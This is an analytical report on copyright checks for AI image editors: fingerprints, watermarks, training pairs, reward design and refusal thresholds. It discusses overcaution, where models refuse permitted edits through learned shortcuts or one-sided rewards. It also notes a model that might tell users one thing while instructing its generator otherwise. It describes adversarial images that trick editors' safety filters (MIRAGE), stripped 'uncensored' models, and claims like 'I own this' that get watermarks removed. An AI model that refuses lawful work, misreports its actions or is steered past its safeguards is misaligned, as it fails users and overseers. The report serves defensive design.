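A 64-bit hash mostly records a picture's broad layout, which many unrelated pictures share. *MONET* shows unrelated pictures with nearly identical hashes, including a shoe, a memory card and a pill icon, each centred on a white background. Product photographs often look like this, and sellers regularly want to edit them.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested the 64-bit hash described above on a registry of nearly 100,000 product photographs. In the idealised calculation, allowing codes to differ by up to 10 bits gives one false match in 100 million comparisons. In the test, the hash produced false matches more often than that even when it accepted only identical codes. When one false match in 10 million comparisons was allowed, it found 37% of the altered copies.

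Larger fingerprints from neural networks did better. The best found about 76% of the copies at the same false-match rate, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65%. Cropping accounts for much of the difference. On images cropped to the middle 70% of each side, PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta, never ranked the original first, while one neural fingerprint did so 98% of the time. All the methods worked well on compressed and resized images, but much worse when the picture appeared inside a screenshot of something else. The best method found the original in only 18% of those cases, and the simple hashes found it in none. This is a serious weakness for an editing service, because many people save pictures by taking a screenshot.

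Even a false-match rate of one in 10 million comparisons is too high for a large registry. If the registry holds 10 million works, each upload would produce one false match on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that, at that size, a service would need a rate of one in a billion to keep the chance of any false match per upload below 1%, but their test was too small to measure a rate that low.

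Near-copies caused most of the remaining errors. For example, the catalogue contained the same artwork on cases for different phones. When the researchers counted each version as a separate work, every method found fewer than a quarter of the altered copies at a strict setting. A second check of small details and their positions did not help, because near-copies share those too. An editing service could tolerate some of these errors, since two versions of a phone case usually have the same owner. Old paintings would cause more trouble, because if several picture libraries register their own scans of one painting, a user's lawful scan may match all of them.

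A match shows that the upload resembles a registered picture, but the person who registered it may not own it. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for manual investigation and don't consider them reliable enough for high-confidence verification.

### Searching the web

A reverse image search compares the upload with pictures that a search engine has collected from web pages. It can find pictures that aren't in any registry, and it returns the pages where matches appear, such as an illustrator's portfolio or an agency's sales page.

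The first result in a reverse image search is often a repost, and the oldest page in the index may be a blog that copied the picture. A working photographer's own pictures are probably online too, so finding an upload on a portfolio page is only weak evidence that it isn't the user's own work. The name on the page is more useful evidence than the picture's presence there. If the page offers a licence, the user could have bought one, but the page doesn't show whether they did.

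A search will miss a picture that someone copied from a private account or a site that blocks search engines. If an outside company runs the search, the service also has to send it the user's picture, which might show a child or a medical document. Running a search on every upload would therefore be hard to justify. A service could search only when the result might change the response, such as when a user wants to put a signed drawing on merchandise.

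### Recognising characters, logos and artworks

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It has learned from captioned pictures what well-known things look like, so it can recognise a studio's cartoon mouse in a new pose or in a child's crayon drawing. Fingerprint matching would fail in both cases because neither upload is a copy of a particular picture.

This flexibility makes such a model worse at telling one picture from another. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, which, like the visual part of many vision-language models, converts pictures into numbers that reflect what they show. It ranked the correct original first for 86% of altered copies. But at the strict false-match rate, only 36% scored high enough to count as matches, because other photographs of similar things scored nearly as high. A model may recognise the same lighthouse in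 two tourists' photographs, but each tourist owns only her own photograph.

Even when a model recognises a character correctly, the character may be out of copyright, like Steamboat Willie, which Sora 2 refused to draw. A model can also misidentify a user's own drawing of a mouse with round ears as a famous character.

A service should ask the model to identify any characters, logos or artworks in the image, rate its confidence, and list the visible features that support its answer. The service can then look up dates and owners separately. If the service only asked whether the image is copyrighted, the model would have to guess at dates, owners and permissions.

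### The user's words and account

The user's instruction sometimes shows that the image is someone else's. "I found this on Pinterest, can you remove the name?" is strong evidence that the picture isn't the user's. "Here's the logo my client sent" also means that someone else owns the work, but suggests that the user has permission to use it. File names can help too. A name containing "preview" and a long catalogue number suggests a stock agency, while a camera's default name suggests a personal photograph, though anyone can rename a file.

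A photographer can upload other frames from the same shoot, and an illustrator may have the pencil sketch or a layered file.

The service should treat account details more cautiously. Many artists work under a pen name, and many people share a name. A design agency's account may contain almost nothing but other people's pictures, all edited with permission. If the service treated that history as suspicious, it would penalise people whose job is to edit clients' work.

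### What owners can add to their pictures

The simplest protection is a readable name and copyright notice, in the picture and in its metadata. A large mark is harder to crop out but spoils the picture, so many illustrators will prefer a small signature near the main subject. The same name should appear on the portfolio page, so a service that finds the page can match it to the signature.

An owner can also add an invisible watermark, a hidden message in the pixels that software can read. If the message leads to a registry entry, a service can recover ownership details that a platform has stripped from the file. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some detectors report watermarks that aren't there. The detectors for the four versions of one system, TrustMark, did so for 6% to 15% of unmarked pictures. The researchers got no false matches when they checked for a specific message, but an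 editing service doesn't know in advance which message an upload should contain. It would need to read the message, find it in a registry and check that the registered picture looks like the upload.

Adding a watermark can also interfere with a fingerprint. In the same tests, it changed one standard type of fingerprint so much that 62% of the marked pictures no longer matched their originals. An owner who uses both should therefore register the fingerprint of the marked picture. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) examines changing a picture slightly before publication to make its fingerprint harder to evade. The changes are barely noticeable for some fingerprints but visibly alter the picture's texture for others.

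Machine-readable reservations are mainly meant for companies that collect pictures to train models. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets owners of works published online use them to opt out of text and data mining, and many websites do this with a file of instructions for crawlers. A user who downloads a picture doesn't get that file with it. A reservation embedded in the image file shows that someone claims rights in the picture, but an editing service can't tell from it whether this user has permission.

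#### Pictures that make an editor refuse

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to prevent edits by making small changes to a picture so that a service's safety filter misclassifies it as forbidden content. The filter then blocks any edit, whatever the user asks for. In June 2026 they tested about 150 pictures on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they report success rates of more than 88% on all three. Most of the protection survived compression, resizing and simulated screenshots, but freely available AI models could be used to remove much of it. The results for xAI's editor also changed noticeably within the month, perhaps because the company had updated its filter.

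*MIRAGE* could help a person who wants nobody to edit her photograph, but it is a crude way to enforce copyright. The filter blocks licensed customers, critics and thieves alike, and even the owner if she uploads the protected version. The user may also see a message that an innocent portrait breaks a rule on something like sexual content. The refusal does not indicate who owns the picture, and an improved filter could end the protection without warning.

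*TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to block only harmful edits. It makes invisible changes to an image that are meant to make an editing model ignore the sexual or violent part of an instruction and carry out the rest. On three open research models, the share of results with such content fell from about half to about a tenth, and ordinary edits changed less than with earlier methods. But the method is also designed to allow ordinary edits, such as turning a drawing into a watercolour. Shen and colleagues did not test it on commercial editors. Nasery and colleagues found that several other methods meant to disrupt the editing model largely failed on commercial services.

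### Why the famous mouse is easier to protect than the fox

A studio's cartoon mouse and an unknown illustrator's fox may have the same legal protection, but the checks are much more likely to detect the mouse.

| Signal | The studio's mouse | The unknown illustrator's fox |
|---|---|---|
| Visible marks | Posters and packaging carry printed notices and a familiar name | A small signature, if nobody has cropped it out |
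| Metadata | Staff can fill it in for every official picture | The illustrator has to know about the fields and enter the details herself |
| Fingerprints | The studio can register thousands of pictures | No match unless she joins the registry |
| Web search | Many pages name the character and the studio | Perhaps one portfolio page, below several reposts |
| Recognition | The model knows the character in almost any pose | The model sees a fox |
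| The user's words | Users often type the character's name | Users usually write "this drawing" |

Of these signals, visible marks favour well-known owners the least, because an illustrator can sign her work without anyone's help. But a service can still connect a famous studio's name with an owner immediately, while an unfamiliar signature could be the user's own.

Famous characters also cause more false alarms, because people parody them, draw their own versions and colour in old versions whose copyright has expired. A service that relies mainly on recognition will therefore often question lawful pictures of the mouse while editing stolen drawings of the fox without comment.

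None of the signals shows whether this user has a licence. The closest is a metadata link to a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone use a work on stated conditions, but most licences are private agreements. A date can suggest that copyright has expired, though being sure may require knowing when the author died and which country's law applies. Checking the picture also can't establish that an edit is a parody or a quotation, because that depends on what the user does with it.

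### Combining the evidence in one estimate

Suppose a user whose account is in the name of Dana Cole uploads a drawing of a fox signed "L. Marsh", and the service wants to estimate the probability that the drawing belongs to someone else. The numbers below are invented, but a company could estimate real ones from a sample of uploads whose owners it had identified.

Start with 1,000 uploaded drawings, of which 400 belong to someone else and 600 to the user. A signature that doesn't match the account appears on 120 of the 400. It also appears on 18 of the 600, because some users have pen names or have changed their names. Each further piece of evidence reduces both groups:

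| Evidence | Someone else's | The user's own | Probability that it is someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uploaded drawing | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| The signature doesn't match the account | 120 | 18 | 87% |
| A search also finds the drawing on L. Marsh's portfolio | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| The user then writes "this is my drawing" | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Or the user instead uploads the pencil sketch for it | 1 | 4 | 20% |

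The missing metadata and the lack of a registry match are left out because, for drawings like this, they are about equally common in both groups.

The search result adds only four percentage points because it largely duplicates the evidence from the signature. An illustrator who signs with a pen name probably has a portfolio under that name too. Suppose a search of all 1,000 drawings finds a portfolio page for 80 of the 400 and 12 of the 600. A system that treated the signature and the search as independent would multiply their effects and arrive at more than 98%. Adding scores from several detectors can cause the same error if they all respond to the same mark.

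If the drawing had no mismatched signature, it would be one of the remaining 280 that belong to someone else or 582 that belong to the user. The probability that it belongs to someone else would then be 32%, lower than before the service checked. Cropping out the signature therefore makes a stolen drawing seem slightly more likely to be the user's own than an average upload.

The service also needs to account for users who have permission. Suppose that 20 of the 60 users who uploaded someone else's drawing are publishers or clients who have the illustrator's agreement. Then 40 of the 66 uploads, or 61%, are someone else's drawing uploaded without permission. Some of those 40 users, such as a reviewer who wants to circle a detail in the drawing, may still be covered by a legal exception.

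## Training the model and its filters

Companies usually teach a model new behaviour in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and a scoring program rewards the better ones. Almost all the published evidence on doing this well comes from chat models that refuse dangerous requests or image models that work from typed prompts, so it may not fully apply to uploads.

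### Turning the policy into graded rules

"Respect copyright" is too vague a rule to grade responses against. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. It also includes short examples of borderline cases, usually with one compliant and one non-compliant reply.

A grader also needs to distinguish serious violations from small ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which help as far as the rules allow. They grade the reply, not the request, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none. A scale for edited pictures might look like this:

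- 0: the model removes an agency's watermark from a preview.
- 0.4: the model designs a "new" cartoon mouse that keeps the studio mouse's face and clothes.
- 0.8: the model repairs a family portrait but blurs the studio's stamp.
- 1: the model colours an engraving from the 1890s.

The grader should see the conversation as well as the picture, because a print-ready cartoon mouse is fine if the user has supplied the studio's artwork and licence.

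### Collecting pairs that differ in one respect

If every watermarked picture in the training data comes with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any request that includes a watermark. Paired examples that differ in only one respect prevent this.

| What stays the same | First version and response | Second version and response |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the watermark" | The name matches the account, and the user uploads other frames from the shoot: edit | An agency's name runs across the picture: refuse and ask for the clean file |
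| A stock preview | "Make the colours warmer for this layout": edit and keep the watermark | "Take off the agency's name": refuse |
| A film poster | "Make the hero run from dirty dishes": edit | "Make a clean copy for shirts I'm selling": offer a new design |
| "Colour this for prints I'm selling" | An engraving dated 1894: edit | A drawing with a stranger's signature and last year's date: ask about permission |

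Two training examples should have different responses only if the model's inputs differ. If two people upload the same unmarked drawing with the same words, and only the person labelling the examples knows which of them drew it, the model can't learn to tell them apart. Both examples should therefore have the same response.

There is good evidence from text that close pairs work better than a large number of ordinary examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to refuse the harmless wording around them. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video can teach a model to refuse "create a video". They rewrote harmful requests to remove only the harmful part, then trained models to answer the rewritten versions. One model refused 1% of ordinary school maths problems after training with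 248 of these examples, compared with 96% after training with about 22,000 general instructions. However, its compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from about 1% to 8%.

The pairs should include near misses. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models could block five famous characters without blocking similar ones. The allowed prompts included other characters from the same franchises and lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears. An editing company could add users' own drawings of mice with round ears. *InGuard* also put all the prompts derived from one source picture in the same set, training or test, so that a model couldn't do well on the test by remembering the picture.

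Several people should label each example independently, including someone who knows copyright law. If three would have the model paint the illustrator's fox in watercolour and two would have it ask a question first, the company should record the split and the reasons for it, and give both responses some credit in training. If a fact about the user was missing, asking may be the right response. If the labellers read the rule differently, the company needs to rewrite the rule before training on it.

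### Writing replies for all five responses

A model that has seen only edits and refusals will probably not start asking useful questions, so the company needs examples of each type of response. Yuan and colleagues produced theirs by giving a separate reasoning model the user's prompt and the written policy, then recording its reasoning and reply. A second model, which also had the policy, discarded unsafe replies. They then trained the new model on the prompts without the policy, so that it learned to apply the rules from memory.

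Their model chose between a direct answer, a partial answer within the rules, and a refusal that offers something else. An editing service would have to add two more options, flagging a concern and asking the user a question. It would also need to train two outputs together, because the chat model writes to the user and separately instructs the image generator. The model could tell a user that it has kept the studio's stamp while sending the generator an instruction that doesn't mention it.

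*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that turns bare refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives, but deliberately doesn't change which requests the model refuses. That would help the shopkeeper who wants a studio's cartoon mouse on her shirts. It wouldn't correct wrong refusals, so a user whose own drawing triggers a refusal would still be refused, though more politely.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

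The simplest score that treats the two mistakes alike is:

score = −(wrong compliances + wrong refusals)

Take 100 requests, of which the policy allows 80 and forbids 20, and three models that behave differently:

| Model | Wrong compliances | Wrong refusals | Score with both penalties | Score without the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits everything | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 80 | −80 | 0 |
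| Judges each request, with some errors | 4 | 6 | −10 | −4 |

When training uses both penalties, a model scores highest by judging each request individually. Without the second penalty, for refusing acceptable requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Even a model that starts out judging requests will drift towards refusal, because refusing a doubtful request can raise its score but never lower it.

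Xue and colleagues observed this effect. Their training formula gives weight α to refusing harmful requests and 1 − α to answering harmless ones. Before training, one model refused 2% to 4% of the harmless rewrites. After supervised fine-tuning with α set to 1, which gives no weight to answering harmless requests, it refused 96% to 100% of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 45% to 71%. Giving weight to harmless requests therefore isn't enough by itself, probably because the harmless examples also have to resemble the harmful ones.

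Counting mistakes doesn't distinguish a good partial edit from a poor one. Yuan and colleagues instead multiply two grades, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks a model to brighten a stock preview and remove its watermark. Using invented grades, doing both scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Brightening the picture, keeping the watermark and asking for the clean file scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the user had wanted only the brightening, a bare refusal would still score 0.1, compared with 1 for the edit, so the formula also penalizes wrong refusals.

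This depends on how the grader measures helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also give credit for well-reasoned refusals and useful alternatives. If a polite refusal of an allowed edit earned 0.8, the model would lose little reward by declining. The grader should therefore be told whether the policy allowed the edit, and should give a refusal a low grade if it did.

The method worked well on text. In a comparison designed to change only the safety training, human reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. Those prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the wider tests didn't cover copyright. Partial help may also be harder to give in pictures, because a slightly vaguer drawing of a studio's mouse still shows the protected character,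 whereas a chat model can leave the dangerous details out of an explanation.

### Choosing where to put the behaviour

The conversational model is the natural place for most decisions because it has the earlier messages, such as "my client sent this logo", and can reply with a question. But retraining it may disturb its other behaviour, users can try to argue it out of a refusal, and some programs call the image generator directly.

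A separate monitor is easier to update because the company can retrain it without changing the chat model. It can also inspect the finished picture. OpenAI tested the combined safeguards of its main Images 2.5 model on prompts meant to produce forbidden images. About 77% ended in a safe picture, the checks blocked about 22%, and about 1% produced a forbidden picture that got through. But a monitor that doesn't receive the conversation can't take a designer's licence into account. The chat model could pass it a short note, such as "repair the tear, keep the stamp", and the monitor could check that the stamp is still there.

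A monitor can also give advice instead of blocking. CopyGuard, which Xu and colleagues built for text shown in images, looks for a copyright notice and, if there is none, searches the web for the work's current status. It also assesses the user's request and suggests a safer one, then passes a warning to the model. With CopyGuard, Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate for requests to reproduce protected text without a notice rose from under 1% to 62%. The search lets the tool account for expired copyrights, but when it finds a notice, it skips the search and treats the work as protected. An image editor that did the same would misjudge old prints with expired copyrights and users' own photographs that carry a notice.

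The third place is the image model itself. InGuard reads the numbers that the image model converts a prompt into and sorts prompts into benign, risky and unsafe. Prompts for a famous character count as risky, so InGuard shifts those numbers away from the character instead of refusing. Partway through generation, a detector estimates the finished picture and stops generation if the character still appears. On five models, InGuard matched or slightly exceeded the safety of conventional outside filters, at about 98% to 99%, and it blocked or noticeably altered 3–5% of harmless requests, compared with 9–11% for those filters. These figures combine results for characters with results for sexual and gory content.

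InGuard would need changes to work in an editor. Its tests used only typed prompts, and shifting the prompt away from a character does little if the upload already shows that character. The detector is more promising, but it recognizes only five characters and has no information about permission. For now, a company would do better to let the chat model choose the response and give the monitor a few clear rules, such as blocking the removal of agency watermarks.

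#### When the weights are public

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone can then run the model without the company's monitor. InGuard leaves the weights unchanged, so a user could leave it out too. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but people have released "uncensored" versions of models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Xue and colleagues started some of their experiments from these versions, which complied with 78% to 91% of the harmful requests in three tests before retraining.

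The publisher can't fix a mistake in copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so much of the responsibility shifts to whoever offers the model as a service. *PixelART* (2026), which presents a tool for splitting a flat design into editable layers, recommends that such services refuse uploads that match protected material and reject requests aimed at watermarks or signatures. Rejecting watermark and signature requests is a reasonable default for a tool that can't ask questions, but refusing all uploads that match protected material would turn away designers who upload their own work.

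### Producing an alternative with CopyJudge

When the right response is an alternative edit, the service has to make sure the new picture is different enough. CopyJudge, by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, compares a generated picture with a known original and revises the prompt if they are too similar. It uses several instances of GPT-4o:

1. One instance describes both pictures, including their composition, theme, colours and distinctive details.
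2. Another removes what copyright probably doesn't protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns. For Mickey Mouse, it keeps the exact combination of red shorts, oversized yellow shoes and round black ears.
3. Three more compare what remains. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason, after seeing example pairs that people have scored.
4. The three read one another's answers and may change their own. They stop when their scores are within 0.1 of each other, or after five rounds.
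5. A final instance combines the answers into one score. CopyJudge treats a score above a set threshold as infringement.

If the score is too high, another model uses the judges' reasons to rewrite the prompt, changing as little as possible. For example, a request for a character "like Mickey Mouse" becomes one for a cheerful mouse with rounded features and bright clothes. The system then makes and judges a new picture. When the service controls the image model, CopyJudge can also search for a starting pattern of random noise that produces a lower score.

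#### How well it works

CopyJudge correctly classified 55 of 60 cartoon pictures and 56 of 60 artworks. The best rival method, which its developers had trained on a different kind of picture, got 37 and 49 right, though a simpler similarity measure got 54 of the artworks right. On 4,000 more varied pairs, CopyJudge was right 76% of the time and that rival 80%. Judging by the scores of the weakest methods, only about 27% of those pairs counted as infringing, so a program that never found infringement would have been right about 73% of the time, nearly as often as CopyJudge.

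The artwork test also shows that CopyJudge measures similarity more than infringement. The ten artworks included the *Mona Lisa*, *The Birth of Venus* and *Starry Night*, which anyone may copy.

Revising the prompts lowered the average similarity score for cartoon characters from 0.81 to 0.45 on Stable Diffusion 2, and adding the noise search lowered it to 0.35. On DALL·E 3, with prompts that didn't name the character, the score fell only from 0.78 to 0.55. The new pictures matched the original prompts somewhat less well. CopyJudge both guided the revisions and graded the results, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the prompts to its scoring.

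Its mistakes came mainly from giving too much weight to composition and from failing to recognise real people. In one case, it rated two colourful street scenes as very similar when people considered them quite different. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested automated judges on written works under EU law and found them less reliable on borderline cases than on cases of very high or very low similarity. A replacement character will often be a borderline case.

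#### Adapting it to uploads

CopyJudge needs the original work for comparison, and an editing service has the user's upload. But users usually want the result to resemble their upload, so the service should run the comparison only after deciding that an alternative is needed. Rewriting the prompt won't help if the image model still receives the protected picture. For the illustrator's fox, the service could ask the image model for "a sleeping fox in watercolour for a book cover" without giving it the drawing, then compare the result with the drawing. That comparison could still miss a resemblance to another artist's fox.

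One judgment took about 89 seconds in the 2025 tests, and a full round of judging and prompt revision took about 102 seconds. Ten rounds would take about 17 minutes, which is far too long for someone trying out backgrounds, though newer models may be faster. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) uses a faster method, which is to instruct the image model to be creative and avoid infringement. It also examines how reducing infringement can make pictures less relevant to the request.

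No system from 2026 appears to apply CopyJudge's whole process to uploaded images. *AMCR* (2025) criticises existing methods for often acting only after generation and calls for protection from the prompt through to the finished picture. An image-editing model would still have to handle the upload as well.

*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* is the closest 2026 work built for editing, but it solves a narrower problem. It presents SafeMark, which keeps an invisible watermark readable after an edit. With the editor FLUX.1 Kontext, software could still detect the mark in 98% to 100% of edited pictures. SafeMark sometimes softened fine textures such as brush strokes, a drawback for editing paintings. SafeMark could help a service edit with limits, but it doesn't make a copied fox any less similar to the original.

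### Shortcuts that a model can learn

A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, as OpenAI acknowledges. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a text model during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the model learned to rely on the standard formatting around each request. From then until about step 100, it refused more and more harmless requests, apparently because they contained sensitive words. Its reward was already close to the maximum, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well. After about step 100, the training signal was too weak to correct much.

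An editing model could learn similar shortcuts, and each would show up in a different test.

| Shortcut | How it shows in testing |
|---|---|
| Any copyright sign means refuse | The model edits a user's photograph, then refuses the same edit after she adds her own notice |
| Any signature belongs to someone else | It refuses an artist whose signature matches her account |
| The word "watermark" means refuse | It refuses "add my watermark to this" |
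| Only famous work needs protection | It questions a parody of a studio's mouse but copies a stranger's signed fox for merchandise |
| A polished picture belongs to a professional | It refuses a user's sharp phone portrait but accepts a blurred screenshot of a photographer's work |
| "I own this" means edit | Adding those words gets an agency's watermark removed |

Testers can look for shortcuts they haven't thought of by hiding one part of the input at a time. Liu, Sun and colleagues mask each word of a request and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. For an image, a tester could cover the signature, the copyright notice and the main figure in turn. If the model makes an edit it had refused once a © on a book in the background is covered, its refusal depended on an irrelevant symbol.

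Test prompts can also contain accidental clues. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) added details such as a character's franchise to its prompts and warns that this may have raised the refusal rates it measured. Users who upload a picture often type only something like "make this brighter", so the tests need many such requests.

The usual remedy is to add training pairs that target the shortcut. Liu, Sun and colleagues keep the sensitive words but make the request harmless, then train the model to answer it. This, combined with a change that makes the model depend less on formatting, cut wrong refusals by more than 58%. For the copyright sign, the company could add pictures with the user's own notice, an expired notice and a notice on an object in the background. It should then retest forbidden edits, because a model that has learned to ignore the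 © on a book may also ignore the one on a photographer's portrait.

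## Counting the cost of wrong refusals and setting the threshold

A company can train its model to refuse more or less often, but first it has to decide how many wrong refusals it would accept to prevent one wrong compliance. That number depends on how much harm each mistake does and on how rare forbidden requests are.

### Who loses from a wrong refusal

In March 2026 a photographer asked Adobe's Firefly to remove a watermark from a black-and-white picture of an Indian woman with a baby. *The prompts I gave to Firefly gave totally incorrect images* (frannyji, 2026) reports that Firefly returned a colour photograph of a white baby. The photographer then asked Firefly to keep the same people, and it produced a different baby, asleep.

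An Adobe community manager said the picture might be copyrighted, and that the system sometimes ignores such an upload without showing a warning. The manager offered to test the picture if the photographer was confident that it was "not copyrighted". That was the wrong condition, because the photograph was almost certainly under copyright and the photographer owned it. No one in the thread established the cause. Firefly may simply have failed at the edit, and the photographer could not tell a malfunction from a refusal.

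Studios have the same problem with characters they own. Scenario warns them to expect mistaken blocks, especially from Google's models, whose classifiers "cannot distinguish between your licensed IP and an infringing use". A job can fail near the end, and an artist on a deadline loses that time even if the job is refunded.

Wrong refusals cost hobbyists less money, though they can look sillier. In *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, GunnarAndRiby describes uploading pixel art of two stuffed toys to make an intro for a homemade game for their son. Sora 2 Pro blocked the request, but a faster version of the same model accepted it. Another forum member guessed that the teddy bear or the rabbit might be copyrighted. The Sora app ended in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). A complaint about ChatGPT, *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*, is weaker evidence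 of a wrong refusal. The user says the characters came from an original story but also calls some designs "fandom-inspired", so the filter may have matched someone else's work.

Teachers and parodists often need the protected work itself, so they can't easily ask for something else. Rewording a blocked request can also lose what the user wanted. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that image models tend to refuse. People judged that only 66% of the rewrites in one category and 44% in another kept the original meaning. Those prompts concerned sex and crime, but a parody probably loses at least as much of its meaning when it no longer resembles its target.

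### What people ask to have edited

The edits people want made to their pictures are a better guide than forum complaints, which don't show who would receive most of the wrong refusals. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* analyses 82,976 requests for picture edits that people posted on Reddit from 2013 to 2022 and from late 2024 to early 2025.

People and related subjects, such as faces and clothes, made up 53.5% of the requests, pets and other animals 10.1%, and text and logos 10.6%. Deletion was the most common action, at 32.9% of all edits, often to remove a stranger, a pole or a blemish. About 11% of the deletions, or less than 4% of all edits, concerned text or logos. Some of these must have been captions and date stamps, so watermark removal probably made up a smaller share.

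Several of the sample requests would test a copyright filter. One person wanted someone to "colorize and touch up my grandma", which could involve a portrait studio's copyright. Another wanted to add a copyright watermark, and a filter that reacts to the word "copyright" would mistake this attempt to assert copyright for infringement. A third wanted SpongeBob in a Yankees cap, which combines a studio's character with a baseball club's logo.

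The Reddit data probably include too few designers working for clients, because people who post there are willing to show strangers their pictures. Nobody recorded who owned each picture, and about 5% of the labels in a checked sample were wrong. Still, a filter that flags professional-looking portraits would mostly inconvenience people with family photographs.

### How often models refuse allowed requests

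OpenAI's launch tests from March 2025, run with and without refusals by the chat model, still provide the most useful published figures on this trade-off. The last column below shows the number of extra wrong refusals for each extra safe outcome, which assumes that OpenAI calculated both over the same conversations.

| Test material | Safe outcomes | Allowed requests served | Extra wrong refusals per extra safe outcome |
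|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by external testers | 95.5%, rising to 97.1% | 94.1%, falling to 85.6% | About 5 |
| Machine-written conversations | 96.9%, rising to 97.5% | 89.9%, falling to 83.0% | About 12 |
| Text prompts reflecting real use | 92.9%, rising to 93.2% | 99.6%, falling to 99.3% | About 1 |

A company that accepts the tradeoff in the first row must think one wrong compliance is at least five times as bad as one wrong refusal. On everyday prompts, the tradeoff was roughly even and both effects were small, so tests built from attacks overstate how often ordinary users are refused. Even so, if the extra 0.3% applied to 3 billion images a week, a total OpenAI had passed by September 2026, there would be about 9 million more wrong refusals a week.

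These figures cover all of OpenAI's policies, not copyright alone, and the everyday prompts included no uploads. The results also varied by subject, so the average is not a reliable estimate for copyright. Among the external testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut the share of allowed requests that were served from 91.7% to 79.5% for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, but only from 91.2% to 88.4% for erotic content.

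OpenAI's newer cards don't update the comparison because neither gives a rate of wrong refusals. The *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports that the filters caught 658 of 685 forbidden pictures, or 96.1%, in the standard mode. The September card for Images 2.5 counts the forbidden pictures that got through.

Cheng and colleagues measured copyright separately, using 2025 models and typed prompts. The share of harmless copyright-related prompts refused ranged from 0.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 47% for DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT. DALL·E 3 refused only 5.5% when developers called it directly, so the difference probably came from the checks around the model. The ChatGPT version also refused more of the harmful copyright prompts, 72% against 34.5%. Across models and subjects, safer systems generally refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two orderings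 matched exactly).

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to trigger refusals, so refusal rates in everyday use should be lower. Some of their harmless labels are also disputable. They treat educational use as fair use, but a panel of three AI judges found harmful content on 16% to 25% of the supposedly harmless copyright prompts for four of the five systems.

### Why most flags can be wrong

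Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly flag innocent requests if forbidden ones are rare. Assume that a service receives a million uploads and that its policy forbids 1% of the requests, or 10,000. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000
- Wrong flags: 3% of 990,000 = 29,700
- Share of flags that are correct: 9,000 ÷ 38,700 = about 23%

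More than three-quarters of flagged users asked for something the policy allows. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions matter most.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23% |
| The filter catches every forbidden request | 10,000 | 29,700 | 25% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of allowed requests | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| It wrongly flags 10% of allowed requests | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
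| The policy forbids 5% of requests | 45,000 | 28,500 | 61% |

A perfect catch rate would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false-flag rate to 1% would double it. A company with one engineer to spare should probably assign that engineer to reducing wrong flags.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the 3% may be optimistic. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* tested how well 14 open models spot characters, celebrities and logos in a set where slightly under half the pictures contained one. The best model was right only 67.7% of the time, and its model family tended to report protected material that wasn't there. Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag a studio's own artist, because it doesn't check whether the user has permission to use the material.

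### Deriving the threshold for refusal

Let *p* be the probability that the policy forbids a particular request. This is not the same as the probability that someone else owns the picture, since the user may have a licence or a legal exception. Let C_r be the cost of a wrong refusal and C_c the cost of a wrong compliance. If the service makes the edit, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_c. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_r. Refusing is better when:

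*p* × C_c > (1 − *p*) × C_r

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_r / (C_r + C_c)

If a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong compliance does 4, the service should refuse when *p*, the probability that complying would be wrong, is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5.

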